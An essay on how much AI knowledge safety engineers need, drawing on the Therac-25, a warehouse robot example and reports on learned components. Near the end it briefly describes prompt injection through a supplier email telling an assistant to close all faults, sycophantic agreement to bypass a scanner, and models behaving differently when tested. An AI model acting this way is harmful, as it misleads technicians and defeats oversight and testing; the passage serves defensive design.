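# Whether systems engineers need deep AI expertise to design effective safety controls

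## Safety controls, the people who design them, and what AI expertise means

Systems engineers are responsible for how the parts of a machine, a vehicle or an industrial plant work together, and for how the whole fits its operators and surroundings. Safety engineers look for ways such a system could hurt someone, set requirements that should prevent it, and argue to a regulator or customer that the system is acceptably safe. Many of them trained as systems engineers, and the US Defense Department's *System Safety* lists system safety as a specialty within systems engineering. A safety control, or safeguard, is anything they put in place to stop a hazard from causing harm or to reduce the harm, such as a relief valve, a second sensor, a speed limit, or a rule that nobody enters a robot arm's cage while the arm has power.

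For most of the history of systems engineering, engineers worked with metal, wiring and, later, software that people wrote line by line. Cars, robots and medical devices now contain parts that learned their behaviour from data, and some newer products consist of little besides a general-purpose AI model. Engineers disagree about how much they must learn about AI to keep such systems safe. Some of the disagreement is substantive, but some arises because people use "expertise" to mean anything from a day's briefing to a doctorate.

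### The work, in order

No system is free of danger, so the field sets a threshold for acceptable risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) defines risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate. The tolerable level depends on the setting. An aircraft in military service, for example, may be allowed more risk than the same aircraft in commercial passenger service. The level for commercial jets is now very low. The report cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

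Several organisations have published lists of the steps that lead to such figures, and the lists differ mainly in where they divide one step from the next. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have long specialised in the assurance of critical software and call themselves outsiders to AI, explain their list in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* using the example of an aircraft autopilot. Engineers first describe the environment (the airframe, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the crew) and what the autopilot must do in it, such as hold altitude within a certain range.

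The next step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances in which the system could cause harm, such as the autopilot pitching the nose down when nobody has commanded it. In *System Safety*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, Fairley, Pyster and Squires quote the US military's definition of a hazard, which includes potential conditions as well as real ones. The analysts therefore have to imagine events that have never happened. In the risk assessment that follows, they give each hazard a severity and a probability, and use both to decide where to focus their effort.

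Safety requirements turn hazards into constraints on the design. A requirement might be that a given failure should not be expected even once in the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type, or that no single fault may lead to catastrophe. The engineers then check whether the requirements deal with all the hazards, and usually have to repeat a step or two. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the engineers add a fire suppression system to deal with fires in the electronics bay, and must then consider what happens when that system fails.

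The Aerospace Corporation's *System Safety* sets out an established order of preference for safeguards. Engineers first try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they design for minimum risk, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and rely on procedures only as a last resort. Options lower on the list depend more on people paying attention.

Verification establishes that the finished system meets its requirements. For conventional software, this mostly means code review, automated analysis and testing. For critical systems, the people who verify should be independent of the people who build. Some verification can continue during operation through a runtime guard, a separate device or program that checks the system's state or an AI component's outputs and can override the system. Once the system is in service, engineers monitor it for anomalies and wear, track known hazards and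 record new ones. Fairley and colleagues note that much safety engineering happens in reaction to accidents, and that many improvements in aircraft came from accident investigators' recommendations.

Bloomfield and Rushby also make a sweeping claim about this process, that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They say the failures came earlier, when people missed a hazard or wrote a requirement that did not deal with it. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down because of one faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The process had not dealt with how likely or how dangerous that fault was. If they are even roughly right, the scarce skill in safety engineering is foreseeing hazards. Both sides of the dispute over AI expertise can use this point. One can argue that hazard analysis is the safety engineer's own craft and AI knowledge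 is secondary, or that hazard analysis is where ignorance of AI will do the damage.

### The safety case

The results of all these steps go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), adopts a definition that ties the argument to "a given application in a given environment". The top-level claim might be that a certain vehicle is acceptably safe in a certain factory among trained staff. Narrower claims support it, evidence such as test results and analyses supports those, and the argument sets out why the evidence is good enough. Critics can then challenge specific claims, and whoever must approve the system has a definite case to judge. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor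 fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

The application and environment matter because hazards lie in a component's surroundings, so engineers cannot call the component safe in isolation. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. On this view, engineers cannot judge whether an AI is safe until they know what it is part of and where it will run.

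### A warehouse robot

A mobile robot carries loads around a warehouse where people also walk. It has a drive, a battery, a computer that plans its routes, and a camera. Software trained on pictures of people marks where it detects a person in the camera's images, and the route planner uses that position to slow the robot or steer it around the person.

The robot also carries a conventional laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a flat plane at a fixed height and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. When something lies inside a set zone around the robot, a safety controller (a small, simple computer dedicated to this purpose) stops the wheels, regardless of the route planner's commands. The scanner and controller together form a runtime guard, and neither contains any trained components.

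Commercial robots have much the same parts. The manufacturer ABB lists laser scanners, a safety controller and load detection among its robots' safety systems, and the scanners switch to a different zone as the speed or load changes. Another manufacturer, MiR, states in its *General safety precautions* that the laser scanners are its mobile robot's only safety-rated sensors, the only ones users may rely on for safety. Only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors can detect obstacles above or below the scanners' plane. Older vehicles had pressure-sensitive bumpers, which, according to the trade magazine Control Design, trigger a stop only after touching the obstruction.

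The process from the previous pages applies to such a robot with little change. A white paper published on ProcessOnline, an industrial automation site, lists its steps under ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks: risk assessment, safety requirements, safety functions with a minimum performance level for each, tests, and information for the user. The standard also gives the warehouse operator duties, because the building counts as part of the system.

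### How a learned component differs from written software

An engineer can check the safety controller by comparing its code with its specification, which is to stop if anything comes within a given distance at a given speed. Nobody can check the people detector this way, because it contains no written rule about what a person looks like. It is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data. Its developers collected images, somebody drew a box around every person in them, and a training algorithm adjusted millions of numbers until the detector's output matched the boxes as closely as possible. The match is rarely perfect, and even a perfect match would not guarantee that the detector works on images outside the training set.

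According to the National Academies, traditional and learned components differ in how they are specified. A traditional component has a written functional specification, while a learned component is specified by its training examples, which are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs the component might meet. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get a response between the two right answers, but some learning algorithms do not readily behave that way. Engineers also cannot fill the gap by writing down the missing rules. The committee gives the example that nobody knows how to state formally what it means for an image to contain a car. Inspecting the trained parameters for gaps does not work for large models, so verification has to rely on testing.

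Testing alone falls far short of the reliability that safety engineers are used to. The committee compares a 5% error rate, which it calls excellent on a well-known image recognition benchmark, with failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the 5% is a rate per image, while failure rates in safety standards are usually per hour of operation. But no plausible conversion between the two would eliminate the gap, which the committee considers essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone.

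Written software can do exactly what its requirements document asks and still fail because a requirement is wrong or missing, as the 737 MAX showed. An engineer can at least check whether the code meets the documented requirements, but that check is largely unavailable for a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby find the difficulty in two steps of their process, specifying how the system works and verifying it. For foundation models, the large general models that developers build into many different products, they also find difficulty in nearly all the earlier steps, because the model's maker does not know the environment in which someone will use it.

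Developers can estimate how much training data they would need to reach a given accuracy by plotting accuracy against the amount of data used so far. The National Academies describe choosing the target accuracy as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate that remains, and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design. For the warehouse robot, that could mean choosing between another 100,000 labelled images and a larger stopping zone for the scanner. This choice directly affects the systems engineer, and it is hard to make well without understanding both the model's data needs and the rest of the design.

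### Three levels of AI knowledge

General AI knowledge means knowing what AI can and cannot do. During the hazard analysis for the robot, an engineer with this knowledge records "detector misses a person in plain view" as an event that will happen at some rate, rather than as a defect that the supplier will fix before delivery. This takes no mathematics, but it does mean unlearning a habit from conventional software, where a wrong output normally comes from a fault that somebody can find and remove.

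A person with working AI knowledge can judge evidence about a model and choose safeguards for it without being able to build the model. If the detector's supplier provides a test report showing high average accuracy, this person asks whether the test images include this warehouse's lighting and people who are crouching or half hidden behind a shelf. They ask for error rates in each situation, because a good average can hide a bad result in a rare one. They also ask whether the detector's confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that when it reports 99% confidence, it is right 99% of the time. Then they decide what the laser scanner has to cover.

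"Deep AI expertise" means specialist knowledge, which is the ability to train, modify and inspect models. The task that distinguishes this level is finding out whether the detector has learned a shortcut, such as responding to high-visibility vests more than to the people wearing them. The specialist changes irrelevant parts of the images to see whether the output changes, traces which regions of an image drive a detection, and retrains the detector on data that don't contain the accidental correlation.

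The National Academies describe the tasks behind these levels (specifying data, calibrating, testing for shortcuts) but do not sort them by how much a person must know, and the line between working and specialist knowledge is not always clear. Reading a calibration result takes working knowledge and repairing a badly calibrated model takes specialist knowledge, but deciding whether a calibration test used the right data could take either. The committee also wants the verification team to be separate from the developers and to write its own requirements for test data, which implies that some people who did not build the detector need much more than general knowledge.

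The claim that engineers need AI expertise can therefore mean three things. Almost nobody would dispute that they need general knowledge. Requiring working knowledge adds a subject to a safety engineer's education without changing the profession, while requiring specialist knowledge means one person must master two professions. Arguments can easily shift from one level to another. For example, a safety engineer must know that detectors do worse on unfamiliar images. This is a good reason to require general knowledge, and perhaps working knowledge, but it doesn't show that the engineer must be able to retrain the detector.

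### Three positions

Some argue that engineers need deep AI expertise because nobody can foresee a component's hazards, or design a safeguard against them, without understanding how the component fails. Others argue that engineers can treat AI as an untrusted black box and rely on external checks and guards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend this view in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. A third view is that a project team needs specialist AI knowledge, but not every engineer on the team does.

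These positions overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby call for closer integration of AI development with traditional safety engineering, which is close to the team position. Safety engineering also already divides its labour. SFIA's *Safety engineering*, part of a skills framework for digital professions, describes safety engineers as working with architects, designers and developers to get safety requirements implemented. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) models a safety engineer's competence as five separate dimensions, including knowledge of the domain and knowledge of the standards, and holds that no single professional leads on all of them. However, the National Academies found that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures and hardly interact, so putting both on one project does not guarantee that they will understand each other.

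The positions differ on whether someone who does not know when and why the people detector fails can still decide where the laser scanner must look and how early it must stop the robot. They also differ on whether people who know more about AI find more hazards or oversee AI systems better, which experiments can test. Finally, they differ on general-purpose AI agents, which are built on a model with no single fixed purpose and can take actions through software tools. A warehouse robot has an obvious safe response, which is to stop, and a scanner can detect when to trigger it. For an agent that writes software or answers a company's customers, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that even specifying correct behaviour is not easy, let alone checking for it.

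## The case that engineers must learn AI in depth

The argument for depth has four premises. Engineers design safeguards against the failures they expect. AI fails in ways that conventional parts do not. Nobody can work out those ways from a specification. An engineer who has to rely on the developer's account of them cannot challenge it. If all four premises hold, whoever designs the safeguard needs to understand the AI, but the premises do not establish how well.

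Engineers faced much the same argument in the 1980s, when they began relying on software for safety functions. The best-documented failure of that period, that of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, is relevant to most of the argument's premises.

### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays. Its two predecessors, older machines with a computer added for convenience, kept their hardware interlocks, which block the beam when the machine is in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and decided not to duplicate all the old interlocks. One person wrote the program over several years, reusing parts of an earlier one and leaving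 little documentation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine massively overdosed six patients, some of whom died.

AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. The analysts left out remaining programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. They noted that programs don't wear out, and assumed that only faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles would make the computer go wrong. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

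This is roughly how one would analyse a relay, but software fails because of design mistakes that are present from the first day. In the Therac-25, several tasks read and wrote the same memory without proper synchronisation, so an operator's action at the wrong moment could leave the machine wrongly set up. The machine had been used for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident.

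### The premises and their weak points

The machine's dose monitors support the first premise. They were ion chambers, which measure radiation, and the dense beam that caused the overdoses saturated them, so they gave a low reading. AECL had fitted a safeguard, but it didn't work in the failure that happened. Leveson and Turner add that hardware can usually fail in far fewer ways than software, which makes its failures easier to protect against.

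The Therac-20, the Therac-25's predecessor, is a counterexample. It contained the same software error that led to two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but it injured nobody because it still had its hardware interlocks. Nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents, so the designers of the interlocks cannot have had it in mind. They had guarded against a dangerous state of the machine, whatever the cause. Defenders of deep expertise can reply that somebody still had to know which states were dangerous and how to detect them. That is fairly easy for a radiation beam or a robot too close to a person, but much harder for a model that looks for tumours in scans, because no sensor registers a missed tumour. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Engineers must always know the dangerous states, and sometimes they can't identify those without knowing how the component fails.

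*AI is not software* (Manheim, 2024), a forum post, states the second premise, that AI fails differently, most plainly. It points out that a conventional program fails in ways determined by its written instructions. A generative model has no such instructions to correct, so when it misbehaves, its developers train it further or change how they prompt it. One reader offered a better version of the title, that AI is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. That is true, but knowing software isn't enough to understand AI, just as knowing chemistry isn't enough to make someone a good doctor.

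A commenter on *AI is not software* replied that systems engineers already assume that every component can fail. His example was a car with two steering motors, each with its own controller, network link and power supply. The steering fails only if something breaks on both sides during the same drive, and engineers multiply the probabilities and add redundancy until the risk of failure meets their target. He argued that they can do the same with learned components by measuring how confident a model is and whether its current input resembles its training data. Ordinary software can then stop a robot if confidence is low or the input is unfamiliar.

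Manheim accepted the systems engineering but not the conclusion. He answered that engineers who treat these systems as software "are missing lots of critical issues", because AI has different failure modes and calls for a different conceptual model. He didn't name any of the issues in that reply, so it is hard to judge how critical they are. But the commenter then acknowledged that an ordinary software library has no confidence signal, and that whoever writes the surrounding software has to understand what such a signal means. He took Manheim's position to imply that these engineers must "understand deeply how the AI modules work".

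Multiplying the failure rates also requires the failures to be independent. If each side of the steering fails once in 10,000 drives and the failures are independent, both sides fail together once in 100 million drives. But two people detectors that learned from similar images may both miss the same crouching worker, in which case the second detector adds very little. An engineer who knows only the two error rates cannot tell whether the detectors fail independently.

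The third premise is that a learned component has no complete written specification, as the previous section explained. This matters for safety because, as Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, learning theory guarantees a model's accuracy only statistically, and only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If the system operates mostly in conditions that the training data barely covered, the errors can be arbitrarily large.

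Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, nevertheless thinks that engineers can fit learned components into the standard safety process. They would collect training data deliberately for every scenario in the operational domain, and then check how the model behaves between the examples. His proposed check takes two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and blends them in a proportion α between 0 and 1. It compares the model's output for the blend with the same blend of its two separate outputs:

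max over α of | f(αx₁ + (1−α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1−α)f(x₂)] |

If this gap is small for every α, the model behaves predictably between the two examples. A large gap means the output jumps or dips somewhere in between for no reason found in the examples themselves. Dietterich warns that existing methods for computing the gap may not scale, and that no single validation method is enough to ensure safety. Someone also has to decide which examples count as neighbours and how large a gap matters, and a safety engineer with only general AI knowledge could not do that.

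A more awkward problem is that the third premise partly undermines the conclusion. If nobody can read a model's failures off its parameters, specialists can't either. In his follow-up post, *Technologies and Terminology*, Manheim concedes that he had misstated his case and draws the contrast with software more carefully. Every large software project has people who understand at least large sections of it, while a deep learning model need not have anyone who does. A good programmer might have found the Therac-25's synchronisation fault by reading the source code, but a machine learning specialist with every parameter of the people detector would still have to experiment. Specialist knowledge is valuable for choosing those experiments, but it does not supply a list of failures.

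The fourth premise, about trust, has the most vivid support. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without the scanning that spreads it out. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. In February 1986, AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had looked into one in Hamilton, Ontario, the summer before. When users later asked for the source code, AECL refused, and its quality assurance manager said an independent evaluation of the software "might not be possible".

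Regulators of AI could end up in the physicist's position. In a discussion among aviation specialists reported by Aerospace America, one speaker said that regulators don't necessarily have deep technical expertise in-house at first, and that they rely on federally funded research centres and universities. Another, Kochenderfer, cautioned that the engineers who develop a system should not be responsible for all of its validation. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a case study of the US Federal Aviation Administration, names two common obstacles to AI safety work across the federal government, a lack of in-house talent and a lack of agreed ways to test AI systems.

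But a person can challenge a developer without being able to do the developer's job. When AECL submitted test results for one of its software fixes, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration noticed that the figures showed the fix had no effect. AECL's quality assurance manager could not explain this at first, but later said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The reviewer caught the discrepancy with working knowledge, by knowing what the test was supposed to show and reading the table carefully.

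Rules about evidence can also help to some extent. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) describes the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions only on verifiable facts and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost a submarine every three years on average before it set up the programme in 1963, and had lost none of the submarines in the programme in the 54 years since. Other things about submarines also changed, so the rule can't explain the whole improvement. Still, it would have excluded AECL's predicted probability of 10⁻¹¹ without anyone having to read the code. The rule isn't enough for a learned component, because a test result can be verifiable and still come from the wrong test. Somebody who doesn't work for the developer has to judge whether the test images resemble the warehouse.

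The fourth premise therefore strongly supports the need for working knowledge, but supports the need for specialist knowledge much less. It also depends heavily on whether engineers have access to things like source code. The physicist in Marietta asked the right question but lacked the source code, and more training would not have given him access to it.

### Who holds the view, and how strongly

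No prominent advocate seems to claim that every safety engineer must be an AI specialist. Those who come closest sharply criticize the current state of knowledge but propose a fairly modest remedy.

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who has also worked at the US road-safety agency, is probably the harshest critic. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2016, she called the self-driving car community "woefully deficient" in testing and evaluation and faulted the agency for providing no leadership. After working there, she wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the lack of technical comprehension across industry and government was "appalling". Her recommendations are milder. In a keynote talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) proposed workforce development that covers AI fundamentals, the engineering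 of AI systems, risk and ethics. She also wanted organisations to designate a chief officer for AI risk or safety, which would put part of the responsibility in a single post. She advised never using generative AI in safety-critical systems, which an engineer can follow without specialist knowledge.

One of Cummings's examples suggests that some failures of AI products have little to do with machine learning. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, she describes a December power outage in San Francisco during which Waymo's driverless cars stopped to wait for their remote operators, which gridlocked the city. A systems engineer could have foreseen this by asking what happens when every car needs the same help at once.

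Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, told a conference that anyone working on AI that acts in the physical world needs a basic understanding of safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). He thinks people should "at least be literate" in all four, and that someone who has never read anything on one of them should not be doing the work. That standard falls between general and working knowledge. It also applies to AI developers, many of whom, Koopman complained, don't understand what safety assurance involves.

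In his follow-up, Manheim argues that AI needs different people and different expertise from software, much as programming became a separate activity from circuit design. His argument supports a new profession alongside the safety engineer, but it doesn't imply that existing safety engineers should retrain.

### What engineers did about software

Leveson and Turner wanted specialists to write safety-critical software; they did not propose that every engineer learn to program. They insisted that an engineer is not automatically qualified for this work, that a couple of programming courses are not enough, and that safety-critical software demands more training and experience than ordinary software. They expected certification to become inevitable and noted moves in Britain to specify the courses these specialists must take.

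Leveson and Turner addressed the rest of their advice to the people who work with the specialist. They said system designers should keep the hardware interlocks and ensure that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. They also quote a medical physicist, Rawlinson, who suggested that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before anyone uses it. AECL's final correction plan included an independent hardware shutdown, a position sensor on the machine's turntable and more than twenty software changes.

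To do better, the analysts of 1983 needed to know that a program can be wrong from the start, but they did not need to be programmers. Knowing this about software is equivalent to having general knowledge of AI. Even that lesson has spread slowly. Leveson found in 2017 that many hardware engineers still trusted software enough to remove hardware protection that had once been common.

She also concluded that almost all software-related accidents came from flawed requirements and that coding errors like the Therac-25's rarely caused them, and she called for computer scientists to learn more about engineering for safety. If AI follows the same pattern, teaching safety engineering to machine learning developers may prevent more accidents than teaching machine learning to safety engineers. AI may not follow the pattern exactly, because some of a learned component's requirements are in its training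 data, and a safety engineer must know enough about machine learning to check them there.

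## What specialist knowledge the work draws on

To check requirements that sit in training data, an engineer has to know what training does with the data. Much of the older toolkit is no help. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, cite an analysis of the car industry's software safety methods which found that about 40% of them do not apply to machine learning models. The figure developers usually report instead is the share of wrong answers on labelled examples that the model did not meet in training:

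R̂(h) = (1/m) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here h is the model, m is the number of examples, and yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ. The term being summed is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The result predicts the error rate in service only if the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. It also counts every mistake equally, whether the detector misses a person or draws a box around a broom. Most failures of learned components result from one of these two limits.

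### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give three causes, the most obvious of which is a gap in the training data's coverage. For example, a detector trained on daytime photographs will do worse in a loading bay at dusk. The National Academies cite a robot that learned to grasp objects, whose success rate dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed.

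Simulation is another cause. Developers often train on computer-generated scenes because they can't stage hundreds of near-collisions with real people, but rendered people don't look quite like real ones. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a pedestrian emergency braking system entirely inside a driving simulator. They warn that the simulator particularly limited the negative examples, meaning objects that are not pedestrians. They used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, but real roads have far more confusing objects.

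The third cause is easy to overlook because no individual input has to be new. Training keeps the overall error low by allowing more errors on uncommon cases, so the overall error rises when those cases become common. The committee mentions medical imaging systems trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. In the warehouse, if the detector misses 1% of standing people and 20% of kneeling ones (invented figures), it misses about 1.4% overall when 2% of people are kneeling. If the warehouse starts a night-time stock count and 30% are kneeling, it misses 6.7%, although the software hasn't changed.

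These causes affect how engineers write down the operational domain, the conditions under which the system may work. General knowledge is enough to expect trouble outside the domain, but engineers need working knowledge to describe the domain by the conditions that affect the model. An engineer used to conventional parts will list temperature and floor slope, and may leave out the colour of the uniforms or low sun through the dock doors. Someone must also decide how the robot detects that it has left its domain. The National Academies point out that a check that relies on a learned component will also make errors. For lighting, a plain light meter may be the better choice.

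### Spurious cues and rare cases

Training favours any pattern that lowers the error, including patterns unrelated to the object being identified. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. An ordinary test can miss this problem because the test photographs usually come from the same collection and have the same snowy backgrounds, so 98% accuracy would not show that the model recognises bears.

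If the warehouse detector relies on high-visibility vests, the people at most risk are visitors and drivers who come in without one. The engineer could make vests compulsory, but that rule would then be a weak safety control because it depends on everyone's compliance. An engineer with working knowledge of AI can ask whether the detector relies on vests, but finding out takes a specialist, and even the specialist's tools have limits. Mohseni and colleagues note that developers use methods for explaining a network's outputs mainly to improve the network, and that nobody has proved these explanations complete. If a heat map highlights a worker's outline, for example, the vest may still have affected the detection.

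A model can do badly on rare cases because they barely affect its overall accuracy. If 20 images out of 10,000 show someone lying on the floor, a model that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Developers can give these images more weight in training or collect more of them. The National Academies also recommend setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, based on how severe the harm would be. Developers need the safety engineer to tell them the severity, because they can't get it from the images.

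Gaps in training data can be large. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. Anyone who asked for a breakdown of the data by sex would have seen the problem without knowing how the model worked.

### Calibration and the confidence threshold

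The detector's confidence scores can be accurate overall but wrong in particular places. Suppose it reports 90% confidence for 1,000 of the boxes it draws, and 900 of them contain a person. If 800 of the boxes come from bright aisles, where 780 are right, and 200 come from a dim loading bay, where 120 are right, the detector is right 97.5% of the time in the aisles but only 60% of the time in the bay. A calibration test also covers only the boxes the detector drew, so it doesn't count workers the detector missed entirely.

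The route planner needs a threshold, the confidence above which it treats a box as a person and stops. With invented figures for 10,000 images, of which 1,000 contain one person each, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | People missed (of 1,000) | Needless stops (of 9,000 empty images) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 450 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds 30 more people but causes 405 more stops. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in warehouse robots, which lose efficiency because they slow down, stand still or take wide detours whenever a person enters their path.

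If the confidence p is calibrated, the engineer can work out the threshold from the costs. Let M be the cost of driving on when a person is there, and S the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is better when pM > (1 − p)S, which means

p > S / (S + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the detector's confidence that a box contains a person is above 1%. Suppose the detector is badly calibrated, and 5% of the boxes it scores at 0.5% contain a person. The robot applies the formula correctly but wrongly drives on, with an expected harm per box equal to 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 needless stops, compared with 0.95 if it had stopped.

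Choosing M and S is a safety engineering task that a machine learning specialist cannot do alone. Repairing the calibration does require a machine learning specialist. The National Academies say this repair needs comparatively little data, but the data must match operating conditions as closely as possible. Mohseni and colleagues say the probabilities that deep networks produce do not fully represent their uncertainty, so high confidence does not guarantee a correct answer.

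It also helps to know where the uncertainty comes from. Some of it, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little data, and more images will reduce it. The rest, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from things like sensor noise, inconsistent labels or a person hidden behind a rack. More images of the same kind won't show what is behind the rack, but a second camera at the end of the aisle might. Telling the two types apart usually takes a specialist, and an engineer who can't do it may spend the budget on the wrong fix.

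Engineers also have to convert a miss rate per image into a risk per encounter. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a driving scenario in which the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever hid the car in the first will probably hide it in the next thirteen. If each image instead had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability of fourteen in a row would be only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. Engineers therefore need to know how often long runs of misses occur, which they can't work out from the average miss rate.

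### Objects the model has never met

A detector's developers can't photograph everything that will cross a warehouse floor, so they may add a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. The novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of the new input with its representations of familiar inputs. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. If every worker in the training images was on foot, the network may have no feature that distinguishes walking from riding. A worker on a kick scooter would then get the same representation as a pedestrian, so no alarm would go off and the route planner would plan for someone moving at walking pace.

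Borg and colleagues instead used a novelty detector that compresses each image by about 97% and then rebuilds it. The network was trained only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and an error above a set limit marks the image as novel. The detector was so unreliable on close-up images that the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

Their braking system also required a decision that has little to do with machine learning, which is how the car should respond to something unfamiliar. They worried about cars braking hard for no reason, so a novelty alarm stops the system from braking. Once the system has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images contain, so it would not brake for a real pedestrian who looked odd in one image. That may be tolerable where a driver is still in charge. The warehouse robot needs the opposite response,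 because it can simply slow down when it meets something unfamiliar. A machine learning specialist could build a good novelty detector and still connect it to the wrong response.

Dietterich says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. Developers can hold back some known oddities and count how many the detector catches, but the National Academies note that this assumes future oddities will resemble the known ones, which nobody can check before deployment. The robot therefore needs protection that works without the detector, and somebody has to keep monitoring it after installation. Dietterich proposes counting anomalies and near misses as early signs of new kinds of failure, but warns that some near misses leave no trace. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, a car required to keep 2 metres clear will record that it did. Similarly, a warehouse worker may often step aside for the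 robot without its log showing this, and the worker needs only general knowledge to report it.

### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can compute small changes to an image that change a vision model's answer, and the National Academies report that stickers on real objects have done the same. Their committee found that models had not got much above 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks. Mathematical proofs of resistance exist, but they cover narrow kinds of change and don't scale to large networks.

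Whether deliberate attacks on the model matter depends on who can get near the robot and what motive they would have. The risk may be acceptable in a warehouse with vetted staff, but it probably isn't for a delivery robot on a public pavement. General knowledge is enough to raise the question, but testing the model's resistance to attack is specialist work. Borg and colleagues note that ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned, explicitly excludes deliberate attacks. A safety team that follows the standard may assume the security team is handling them, while the security team may never have heard of the problem.

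### Language models

The warehouse might also give its technicians an assistant based on a large language model that answers questions about the robots and can open and close maintenance tickets. The assistant can fail in ways that a person detector cannot.

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, without checking the result against the world. On a subject that its training data barely covered, it may produce a plausible but false answer, such as a torque setting in the right format with the wrong number. The engineer has to decide which answers a technician may act on directly. For settings that matter to safety, it is better for ordinary software to look up the value and display the page from the manual.

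Models also tend to agree with the user. Developers commonly tune them on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right. A technician who asks, "The floor's empty, so I can bypass the scanner for a quick test, can't I?" may get a yes that a neutral question would not have produced. An analyst who wants a second opinion on a hazard should therefore ask the model without mentioning the first opinion.

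Prompt injection, or manipulation through the input, works because instructions and material arrive in the same stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. If a supplier's email contains an instruction to close all open faults, the assistant may follow it. The engineer can assume that such attacks will sometimes succeed and work out the worst the assistant could do. If it can draft ticket closures but a person has to confirm them, the worst case is a nuisance. Working knowledge is enough for that decision, but testing how easily an attacker gets through takes a specialist.

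A supplier can replace the model in a product without changing the product's name, and instructions or filters that worked with the old model may fail with the new one. Buyers can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and can rerun a set of test questions after each change. These tests are not fully reliable, because some models behave differently when the input looks like a test.

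How often these failures occur depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording, so the team has to measure the rate on its own technicians' questions rather than rely on somebody else's benchmark. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no defined operational domain except in narrow applications, and that frequent changes in the technology keep altering the potential harms. Restricting the assistant to one manual and one ticket system at least gives the team a domain to test.

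### Questions for the detector's developer

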